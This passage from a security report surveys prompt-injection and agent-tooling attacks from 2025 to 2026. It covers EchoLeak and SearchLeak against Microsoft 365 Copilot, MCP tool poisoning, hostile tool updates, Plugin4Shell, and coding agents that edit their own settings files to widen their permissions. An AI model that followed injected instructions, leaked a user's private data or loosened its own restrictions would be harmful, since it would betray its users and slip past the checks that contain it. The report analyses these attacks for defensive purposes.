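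The summer's figures predate the newest models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A test in which no attack succeeds can also mislead. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty, since 0.977^129 is about 0.05. The scenarios were not a random sample, and attackers will look for whatever the testers left out.

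### What repetition does to a low rate

Someone who can send one hostile email can usually send a hundred. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so the chance of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

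Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan results for one, ten and 100 strong attacks on that model, which can be compared with the formula's results.

| Attempts | Formula, starting from 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overshoots, probably because some cases are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half of an agent's tasks, and the other half are immune. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the chance of success on a randomly chosen task is only $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.98^{100})$, about 43%, and it can never pass 50%. But an attacker who can choose the task will avoid the immune half, which raises the chance after 100 attempts to about 87%.

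The formula can also give too low an estimate, because it assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study learned from each failure. VentureBeat cites a related result from the testing company Promptfoo, whose jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack could run over several turns of conversation.

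Many agents also run on the same few models, so a text that works on one agent may work on thousands. In the 2026 contest, one family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks in the organisers' replay set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. An average failure rate of 1% could therefore mean long periods with few failures, followed by a great many at once.

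### What researchers have studied less

All these rates describe the part of the problem that researchers study most. The review by Hossain and colleagues began with 743 records from six databases. Of the papers it covered, 66% dealt with hostile inputs, 41% with the model's reasoning and memory, 28% with communication among agents and with their surroundings, and only 4.7% with harmful actions. The shares overlap because a paper can count more than once. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1.

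Hossain and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience. Anyone with access to a model can try hostile prompts on it, while a study of harmful actions may require a complete working agent. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo partly close the gap because they check what the agent did, but their tools are simulations that researchers wrote for the test. A model could resist every attack in these benchmarks and still run inside a framework with a bug that lets outsiders execute code, or behind a server that accepts tool calls from strangers.

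### Whether better training can solve the problem

The optimistic case starts with training, which clearly helps. In the 2026 contest, robustness depended more on which company had trained the model than on general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of graduate-level science, but 8.5% of attack attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 4.8% against Kimi K2. Newer models also tend to do better against the same attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the contest's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. With an automated attacker like GPT-Red, a developer can keep generating new attacks to train on instead of reusing last year's. This approach has some precedent in image recognition. Nasr and colleagues note that training on a fixed set of attacks failed there, but generating new ones during training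 gave meaningful protection.

That protection covered only the kinds of attack used in training. This is the main difficulty with relying on the method for agents, because an attacker can write anything. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The proof mentioned earlier also rules out perfect prevention in models that do not enforce a separation between instructions and data. The success rate of attacks could still fall a long way, so the practical disagreement is about how low it has to be.

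For some agents, the acceptable rate of successful attacks is extremely low. If a company wants less than a 1% chance of any breach over 10,000 independent hostile attempts, the formula gives a maximum success rate of about one in a million per attempt. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, even for only the attacks they had thought of, testers would need roughly three million attempts without a single success. That is more than ten times as many as in the whole 2026 contest, which spread its attempts over 13 models.

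A 2% attack success rate after 15 attempts is a large improvement on 2024, but it is hard to accept for an assistant that can pay invoices. A company could reasonably accept a much higher rate for one that can only suggest restaurants. Better training lets fewer attacks through, but the damage from those that succeed depends on the agent's permissions. Dziemian and colleagues therefore also call for system-level defences, which limit what an agent can do even when the model has followed the wrong instructions.

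## 2025 and 2026: assistants that leaked private data without running any code

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that a single email could extract private documents from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its public identifier is CVE-2025-32711. The attack worked without running a program on anyone's machine, even if the victim never opened the email.

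### EchoLeak

When a user asks Copilot a question, it searches for relevant material and adds the results to the text the model reads, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), an account by the people who found the vulnerability.

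EchoLeak depended on three features of this design. Email from outside the organisation could enter the model's context, the same context could contain the user's private documents, and displaying Copilot's answer could send a request containing private data to an outside server.

The flaw is called "zero-click" because the victim never had to click anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the hostile email still had no effect until the user asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. An attacker could then obtain anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name. The attacker could not obtain material that Copilot had not fetched.

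Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month, and both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a fix. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, which meant it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

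Microsoft lists the flaw as not exploited and tells customers they don't need to do anything, according to its advisory as reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). CISA also recorded no exploitation in an assessment three days after publication, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft is best placed to know whether the flaw was exploited because it runs the service, but outsiders can do little to check.

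Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Both judged that an attacker could exploit it over the network without an account and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Microsoft also judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, but the database's analysts disagreed on both points.

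Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "exploit" here means a working demonstration. The general pattern was older, even in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw found in February 2024, in which an emailed instruction led Copilot to gather data from the inbox and put it in a link. The data leaked only if the victim clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

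### Why the safeguards did not form a boundary

Aim's researchers got past four protections in Copilot. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, and a filter removed outside links from answers. A browser rule called a content security policy limited the sites from which Copilot's page could load content. Copilot also cited its sources, which should have helped users notice when an answer drew on a stranger's email.

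The classifier checked the wording of a message, the link filter checked the form of an answer, and the browser rule checked the destination of a request. The leak was harmful because a stranger's text had determined where the user's private data went, and none of these protections had enough information to detect that. The classifier ran before there was an answer to examine, and the browser rule did not take into account which email had influenced the answer.

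Adding filters helps less when an attacker can tell which one stopped an attempt, because the attacker can then get past them one at a time. If three filters each stop nine out of ten random attempts, this takes about ten tries per filter, or 30 in total. Getting past all three at once would take about 1,000 tries, assuming the filters fail independently. Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot was built, and a determined attacker could do the same.

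Reddy and Gujral instead propose restricting which sources Copilot can use for an answer. They argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. This is a prediction, because they worked only from published material and did not reproduce the attack, but the reasoning is sound for hostile text that arrives by mail.

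It is unclear whether customers could have imposed such a rule themselves. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft reportedly introduced this option with its fix, in which case both could be right.

### Scope violations

Aim's researchers called the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model). By Ravia's definition, this occurs when an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent.

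EchoLeak differs from a conventional access-control bug, in which someone reads data they have no right to read. For example, a customer might change a number in a web address and see another customer's invoice because the developer forgot to check who owned it. Adding the check fixes the bug. A similar check would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the victim was entitled to read both the email and the documents, and Copilot was entitled to read them on the victim's behalf. An auditor reviewing the file-access log would have found only permitted reads.

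Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that borrows those of a more privileged one, which is the same problem as Hardy's confused deputy. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions anyone has authorised.

The term is a better description of how Copilot read the data than of how the data got out. Microsoft had tried to stop Copilot's answers from sending data to outside servers, and Ravia acknowledges that the attack combined prompt injection with traditional web vulnerabilities. Microsoft classified the whole flaw as injection (CWE-74), not as an access-control failure.

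In a comment on Ravia's article *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Simon Willison (2025) doubts that the idea needs a name and argues that this is ordinary prompt injection. Ravia defends a narrower term by citing a precedent. Buffer overflows are errors in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Distinguishing stack overflows from other buffer overflows helped programmers develop stack canaries, marker values that reveal when a stack overflow has happened.

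The precedent applies only partly, because a program can check whether a marker value has changed but has no comparably simple way to check which sentence in a long context caused a model to mention a document. The term is still useful to designers because it identifies the combination they need to prevent. To prevent it, a defence has to use something observable, such as a record of where each piece of data came from.

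### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a test that doesn't require any knowledge of what happens inside the model. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data ($P$), exposure to untrusted content ($U$) and a way to communicate with the outside ($X$). In symbols,

$$\text{theft by injected instructions} \;\Rightarrow\; P \wedge U \wedge X.$$

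Removing any one of the three therefore blocks the theft. An agent with all three leaks data only when the model follows the hostile text. Willison argues that the user of such an agent is relying only on the model's resistance to that text.

A hypothetical firm that manages rented flats uses an assistant to read its inbox, open tenancy files that contain bank details, and send replies. A stranger sends the firm an email containing an instruction to collect the bank details and send them to the stranger's address. The firm could block this in three ways.

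| Element removed | New arrangement | Why the theft fails | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant sees only the current message and public information | It has no bank details to send | It cannot tell a tenant when the lease ends |
| Untrusted content | The assistant opens only text that staff have written | The stranger's instruction never reaches the model | It cannot help with tenants' mail, which is most of the inbox |
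| A way out | The assistant shows drafts as plain text, and a manager sends them | Nothing leaves until a person has read it | Tenants wait for the manager, who has to check every draft |

All three arrangements work, but each is easy to get wrong. A colleague might forward the stranger's email, so mail from staff may still contain an outsider's text. The tenancy files may include application forms that strangers filled in. Letting the assistant reply only to the sender would not stop private data from leaking, because in this case the thief sent the email.

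The route by which data leaves is also the easiest element to overlook. Copilot could leak data just by displaying an answer. Reddy and Gujral point out that it could not send email on its own, so a list of its tools would have suggested that data had no way out. Willison counts even a link that the user might click as a way out.

The firm gives up less if it removes an element for one task at a time. Reddy and Gujral suggest that an assistant should draw on internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the user explicitly asks for it, without mixing the two. The flat manager's assistant could then summarise a stranger's email in one session and look up a lease in another. But it could not answer a tenant's question about their own lease in a single step, which is what the firm most wanted it to do.

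Companies that sell assistants usually respond by restricting the channels through which data can leave, which disrupts their customers the least. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft since April 2023, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually in this way. But an assistant may have many such channels, and they may not all pass through the user's browser.

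*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research through which a hostile email could lead the agent to find sensitive data in a connected Gmail account and send it out. The request that sent the data came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence of victims.

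### Harm without a leak, and the Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose the flat manager's firm stops the assistant from sending data out but lets it edit the tenancy register. The assistant passes Willison's test because no data can leave the firm, but a stranger's email might still lead it to delete a tenant's record or change the date rent is due.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to include such cases. It names three properties:

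- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally. (To change state is to alter something, such as a file or a booking.)

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should not act autonomously and must be supervised by a person or some other reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

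The assistant that edits the register has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it needs supervision. Meta's example is an email assistant, and Meta's remedies resemble the rows of the table above, though some restrict the assistant less. For instance, the assistant may still send mail, but only to trusted recipients.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomes the wider rule but objects that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. One of Meta's examples fits his objection: a research assistant that browses the web from an isolated browser and fills in forms on arbitrary sites. It has no private data to leak, but a hostile page could get it to post spam under somebody else's name.

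Willison also saw that an exception for A and C would spoil the rule's simplicity. Counting properties is a rough substitute for judging consequences. For example, the rule puts deleting a scratch file and making a payment in the same category because both change state.

Meta acknowledges much of this. It says the rule is meant to address the most severe consequences of prompt injection, not lesser ones such as a false answer, and does not replace least privilege. Supervision can also fail, because a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

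### SearchLeak and ReLeak

In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis disclosed another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's mail, meetings and files. Microsoft had published its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published the details.

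| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Finder | Aim Security | Varonis |
| Public disclosure | 11 June 2025 | 4 June 2026 (advisory), 15 June 2026 (details) |
| Where the hostile text was | In an email | In a link |
| What the victim had to do | Ask Copilot a question | Click the link |
| Microsoft's score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| National Vulnerability Database's score | 7.5 | 7.5 |
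| Known exploitation | None | None |

The second half of the attack was much the same. Copilot searched with the victim's full permissions, and displaying its answer triggered a request that carried private data out. Copilot could reach calendar entries, internal files and emails, some of which might contain login codes for other services. As before, Microsoft had protections on the output and fixed the flaw on its own servers.

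In EchoLeak, the hostile text was in an email that Copilot retrieved from the user's mailbox. In SearchLeak, it was part of a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot treated text from the link as the user's own request. Keeping all outside email away from Copilot would therefore have prevented EchoLeak but not SearchLeak. To remove untrusted content, an organisation has to find every place where an outsider's words can enter, including places people don't usually think of as content, such as links.

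Varonis describes SearchLeak as a chain of three weaknesses, all necessary to the attack. One was the injection through the link. The other two were familiar kinds of web bug, a timing error in the display of answers and a server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a company's server to fetch an address the outsider chooses. Varonis argues that the assistant created a new path to old bugs that attackers could not otherwise have exploited there. Before Copilot, a security team might reasonably have given either web bug a low priority.

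Microsoft labelled SearchLeak "Critical" despite its medium score of 6.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes the gap between Microsoft's score and the database's to the fact that only Microsoft counted the click as required user interaction. Microsoft's reading fits Varonis' account better, since nothing happened until the victim clicked.

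On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs, the renamed team that found EchoLeak, disclosed three more zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called ReLeak. As with EchoLeak, the attacks began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved when the user made an ordinary request. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data could leave by three routes. One of them did involve running code, in a sandbox whose documented block on outgoing traffic failed.

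Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no attacks that exploited them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft had repaired each earlier leak, but until the autumn of 2026 Copilot still had access to both strangers' email and private documents, along with at least three ways for data to leave.

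## 2025 and 2026: tool servers, plug-ins and project files that agents trust

The hostile text in the Copilot attacks came from strangers, but agents also take in material that their users deliberately provide. Developers install tools that other people wrote, add packages of ready-made instructions, and open project folders that contain settings for the agent. In 2025 and 2026 researchers showed that attackers could misuse all of these, sometimes without influencing the model.

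### How MCP connects an agent to its tools

Developers once had to write a separate connection for almost every pairing of an agent and an outside service. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets many agents use the same connection. A program called a server provides the tools. The agent framework contains a client, which fetches the list of tools from the server, gives it to the model and forwards the model's tool calls. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an index of more than 177,000 MCP tools from community contributors.

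An MCP server often runs on the user's own computer. The client starts a local server like any other program and exchanges messages with it directly. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client reaches it over the internet, often after the user signs in.

| | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Where its code runs | On the user's machine | On the operator's machines |
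| What its code can reach | Normally everything the user's account can open | What the client sends it, and any online account the user connects |
| Where its tool descriptions go | Into the model's context | Into the model's context |
| When its code can change | When the user or the client fetches a new version | Whenever the operator likes |

Anyone who installs a local server therefore trusts its author in two ways. The program runs with the user's permissions, so it can read the user's files even if the model never calls it. The author also writes the tool descriptions, which Anthropic and OpenAI put into the system prompt. This gives the author a more privileged position than someone who sends an email.

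A dishonest author can abuse either kind of trust without the other. A local server with accurate descriptions can copy the user's files in the background. A remote server runs no code on the user's machine, but its descriptions can steer the model towards tools that do. Users also combine servers, so the three elements of Willison's trifecta may come from three servers that each looked harmless when added.

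### Instructions in tool descriptions

In April 2025 Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs showed that a server's author could put instructions for the model into a tool's description, a technique they called tool poisoning. Users typically saw the tool's name and perhaps a short summary, while the model received the full description. The attack could work even if the model never called the poisoned tool, because the description was in its context from the start and could affect how it used tools from other servers.

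This is indirect prompt injection through another channel, and mostly a misuse of granted tools, because the server and the client both follow the protocol.

Kan and colleagues' experiments suggest that an attack's success can depend heavily on the software around the model. In one, they changed a harmless tool's description so that it asked the model for an extra, unauthorised tool call, and tested it in seven agent frameworks with the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash. On average the attack reached its exact goal in 20.2% of tasks, but the model made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode. Kan and colleagues think the frameworks' own prompts and ways of organising the work may explain the difference.

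The result suggests that testing a model alone can lead to the wrong conclusion about the agent. It is not a security ranking of the frameworks, because Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models, and with other models the success rate of this attack ranged from 0% to 100% across the same frameworks.

### A sign-in address that became a command

Some bugs in MCP software gave remote servers much more power than users intended. One was in mcp-remote, an adapter that lets clients designed for local servers connect to remote ones. When a user signed in, the remote server supplied the address of the sign-in page, and mcp-remote opened it in a browser without sanitizing it. A malicious server could therefore supply an address that ran commands on the user's machine.

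This flaw, CVE-2025-6514, is an operating-system command injection (CWE-78). As in SQL injection, outside data became part of a command. The security company JFrog found it and rated its severity 9.6 out of 10. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in version 0.1.16 in June 2025, shortly before JFrog published the details. Users had downloaded the package more than 437,000 times by then, though that is weak evidence of how many had connected to an untrustworthy server.

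The same mistake appeared a year later in the coding agent OpenCode. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports that the flaw affected Windows and its built-in Linux environment, but only when a developer started signing in to a malicious server. OpenCode used a popular package to open the browser. Someone had reported the package's behaviour as a risk in 2023 and its maintainers had since fixed it, but OpenCode was still using an older release. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed the flaw on 28 September 2026 in version 1.18.33 by updating the package.

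MCP endpoints can have bugs of their own too, as Microsoft's AutoGen Studio did in 2026.

### Who answers for a malicious server

The protocol's maintainers have mostly responded with guidance. The MCP specification tells clients to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call. The maintainers' later guidance on local servers asks clients to show the user the full command before starting a server, and recommends running the server in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. The specification acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, so client makers have to do that, and users still have to decide which servers to trust.

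Client makers disagree about how far their responsibility extends. Pillar Security, which found the OpenCode flaw, proposed a severity score of 9.8 and asked Anomaly to request a CVE number. According to Pillar, Anomaly answered that a malicious MCP server falls outside its threat model. Anomaly's security policy likewise places user-configured servers "outside our trust boundary". Anomaly published no advisory, and its release notes did not mention a security flaw.

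Anomaly's argument is reasonable for local servers, because a malicious program that already runs with the developer's permissions gains little from a bug like this. But a developer who adds a remote server agrees only to send it requests and read the replies, and the sign-in flaw let the server run code as well. The server may also have been safe when the developer added it. The Hacker News points out that an attacker could take over a server later, or its domain name could change hands.

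Anomaly's decision also makes vulnerable installations harder to find. Vulnerability scanners compare the software on a machine with published records, and this flaw has no record, so they will not flag any of the vulnerable versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. A company has to know about the flaw already to check for it.

### Tools that change after installation

A tool can be harmless when a user installs it and become malicious later. More careful review at installation does not catch this, because there is nothing to find yet. Conventional software has the same problem. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, a maintainer of a widely used Linux compression library spent about two years earning trust before adding a back door.

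In November 2026 Kan and colleagues reported that a tool's existing permissions could persist after somebody replaced its code. They call this the tool update gap and found it in all seven agent frameworks they examined: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose.

For the main experiment, they built a tool that tidies the formatting of a text. They then replaced it with a version that did the same job but also took an action the user had not requested. In some runs it sent a file of invented credentials to a test receiver, and in others it placed an order through a test service or overwrote a research note. The tool's name, description and arguments stayed the same, so nothing in the model's context revealed the change. Across 2,100 tasks, the new version carried out the unauthorised action more than 99% of the time, and the user got an incorrect text in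 only eight tasks.

Kan and colleagues added an automated review of each tool's code before its first use, which the frameworks do not do by default. The review blocked the hostile version in every round when they submitted it first. When they submitted the harmless version first, the review approved it, and the hostile version then replaced it without another review.

The success rate of more than 99% is less alarming than it sounds, because a framework that loads new code will run it. The rate mainly confirms that the researchers' tool worked. They wrote the tools themselves, made each framework load the new version and had their test software answer any requests for confirmation, so the study can't show how often such attacks happen or how quickly a hostile update would reach users. The more important result is that a user who allows a text-tidying tool may, without knowing it, also be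 allowing whatever its publisher later releases under the same name.

Kan and colleagues conclude that permission should apply only to the exact code that somebody examined, and lapse when that code changes. They add that the system should also limit what the code can do. The tool in their example tidies text it receives as an argument, so it needs no network connection and no access to the user's files. If the operating system denied it both, all three unauthorised actions would fail, whichever version was running.

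### What a content hash guarantees

The usual way to tie permission to particular code is a cryptographic hash. A hash function $H$ turns any content into a short string of fixed length, and a change to a single character of the content produces a completely different string. Let $c$ be the code that a reviewer approved. The reviewer records

$$h = H(c).$$

When an agent later obtains some code $c'$, it should run that code only if

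$$H(c') = h.$$

With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct different content with the same hash, so a match means in practice that $c'$ is identical to $c$. Programmers call the recorded value a pin.

The guarantee is exact, but it covers only the content that went into the calculation. A pin on a tool's own files does not cover other packages that the tool loads unless the reviewer includes them. A pin also cannot show that the approved code was safe, so a back door that the reviewer missed remains in the pinned version. With a remote server, the client never receives the code. It can record the tool descriptions and detect when they change, but the operator can change anything else on the server without the client detecting it.

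The agent has to make the comparison after it fetches the code and before any of it runs, using the exact content that will run. Requesting version $h$ from a repository does not guarantee receiving it, so the agent has to compute the hash itself. An earlier check leaves time for something to replace the code before it runs, while some of the code may already have run by the time of a later check.

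Pinning also delays good updates. A company that had pinned mcp-remote at version 0.1.15 would have kept the sign-in flaw until somebody approved 0.1.16. Kan and colleagues tested a looser rule, which accepts a new version if its files are similar enough to the old ones, on three hostile updates and 40 legitimate ones. The setting that blocked all three hostile updates also blocked 22 legitimate ones, including every update that added a feature. When the rule was loose enough to allow all 40 legitimate updates, it blocked only one hostile update. Similarity is a poor guide to safety because a few lines of code can do a great deal of harm.

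Kan and colleagues also tested automated code review and monitored trial runs, and found that each could miss updates designed to avoid it. In their tests, each trial run took about 113 seconds and cost less than one US cent, which they consider expensive. That seems like little time and money for a company about to give a new version to thousands of employees, even if a clean result doesn't prove the version is safe.

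### Plugin4Shell: pins that agents did not check

By 2026 many users of coding agents were installing tools in larger packages. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) describes a skill as a reusable bundle of instructions, which may include scripts. A plug-in can combine skills with MCP servers. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), a standard published in August 2026 lets developers build a plug-in once and use it in every compatible agent. One compromised plug-in could therefore reach users of several agents.

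Users find plug-ins and skills in online catalogues called marketplaces, which attackers have also used, for instance to spread malicious skills for the agent OpenClaw. *Plugin4Shell*, by the security company AIR, describes an earlier experiment in which the company published a malicious skill and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. It also describes how 925 skills already in use were hijacked through the repositories that held their code, affecting 134,000 agents.

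Marketplaces responded by pinning plug-ins to reviewed versions. After a reviewer examines a version, the marketplace records its commit hash, a 40-character identifier for an exact snapshot of a code repository. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

On 17 September 2026 AIR disclosed that four major coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the pinned version of a plug-in but never checked that they had installed it. Someone who controlled the plug-in's repository could therefore substitute other code without breaking the hash, and that code would run with the developer's permissions.

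AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim does not have to do anything when the substitution happens. The victim must, however, use a plug-in from a repository the attacker controls. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: a plug-in's author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. Any of these can happen even if the marketplace and its reviewers make no mistakes.

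They also could not fully repair the flaw, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine. The repair belongs there too. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes it as one line of code that identifies what the agent has fetched and stops the installation if it does not match the pin.

AIR told the four companies in June 2026. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September.

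| Agent | Fixed version | What the company's own pages record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 (June 2026) | The release notes do not mention the fix. AIR says Anthropic confirmed it privately |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a change that verifies the version of a plug-in |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No matching entry in the changelog |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google has moved consumer users to another product |

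OpenAI was therefore the only company whose own notice confirmed a fix. The version number for Claude Code comes only from AIR's account. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, which it says were not affected, so it has a commercial interest in the story. But OpenAI's changelog entry describes the check that AIR had found missing, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

None of the four companies had published an advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number. As with OpenCode, a user who reads release notes to decide when to update would have had little reason to hurry.

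The marketplace route has since become more important. In November 2026 GitHub gave administrators a setting that restricts Copilot users to adding skills, MCP servers and other extensions through plug-ins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. A company can then review what its developers install in one place, but it depends more on each agent installing exactly what the reviewers approved.

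### Project files as instructions and settings

Coding agents also trust material in the project folder they work in. Most of the files there are source code, which the agent reads and edits as data. Some contain guidance for the agent, such as how to run the tests or which style to follow, which the framework gives to the model as instructions. Others contain settings for the framework or the code editor. These settings may determine which actions need the user's approval and which MCP servers to start.

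Keeping such files in the project is convenient because everyone on a team gets the same setup. OpenAI added skills to Codex in December 2025 and let teams share them by storing them in a project's repository. In January 2026, version 0.78.0 of Codex also began loading settings from the project folder. A developer who downloads a stranger's project may get the stranger's instructions and settings along with the code.

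A further problem arises because coding agents need permission to write files in the project. If the settings are among those files, an agent can change its own permissions by editing them. Let $A$ again be the set of actions the agent can take. Suppose one of those actions writes a settings file, and the new settings allow a further set of actions $B$. The agent's real reach is then

$$A \cup B,$$

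although an administrator who inspects the settings beforehand sees only $A$. If $B$ includes a way to change some other program's settings, the reach grows again.

CVE-2025-53773 was a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's Visual Studio editors. Copilot could edit project files without asking the developer, on the assumption that the developer would review the changes later. But changes to a settings file took effect at once, so hostile text in the project could lead Copilot to loosen its own restrictions and then run commands on the developer's machine. Microsoft classed the flaw as command injection (CWE-77), gave it a severity score of 7.8 and fixed it in August 2025.

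Cursor, another code editor with a built-in agent, had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-54135, with a severity score of 8.6. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Aim's researchers, who had found EchoLeak, got Cursor's agent to run code by feeding it hostile data through an MCP server. The agent could create the project's list of MCP servers, and Cursor would then start any program listed there. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3 on 29 July 2025.

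The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months examining AI coding tools and found more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten products, according to BeyondMachines. The work led to 24 CVE numbers. Every product he tested was vulnerable to attacks that used features of the underlying editor, not just of the AI component. Many of these features are older than coding agents. An editor that acts on a settings file is fairly safe while only its owner edits the file, but the same feature becomes dangerous when an agent can edit the file based on text from elsewhere.

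Developers can prevent an agent from changing its own settings by denying it write access to them. In version 0.74.0, from December 2025, OpenAI made the folder that holds Codex's project settings read-only to the commands Codex runs in its sandbox, even when the rest of the project is writable. People can still edit and share the settings. This doesn't protect against hostile settings that arrive with a downloaded project, so some frameworks ask the user whether to trust a folder before they load its settings. The approval usually covers the folder rather than its exact contents, so a later download can bring in new settings under the old approval, much as a tool can keep its permissions after its code changes.

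### Files that leave the sandbox

A sandbox limits what a program can do while running inside it, but not what other programs do with the files that program leaves behind. In *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, Fadilpašić (July 2026) reported that leading coding agents were vulnerable to attacks in which software outside the sandbox reads what the agent has written inside it.

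Coding agents can hardly avoid sharing files, because developers want the finished code outside the sandbox. Programs outside the sandbox should therefore treat files in the shared folder as untrusted. Opening a report in a plain text viewer poses little risk, but a file that the editor loads as settings can in effect give the agent the editor's permissions, however strong the sandbox is.

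## 2025 and 2026: attacks on exposed Langflow servers

Researchers found most of the flaws described so far by looking for them, and many have no known victims. But attackers have repeatedly targeted Langflow since 2025. It is an open-source program for building agents and other AI workflows, called flows, by dragging components onto a canvas and connecting them. IBM acquired Langflow along with the company DataStax, and by August 2026 the project had about 153,000 stars on GitHub.

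The intruders in these attacks sent their code straight to the server, without going through a language model.

### What a Langflow server holds

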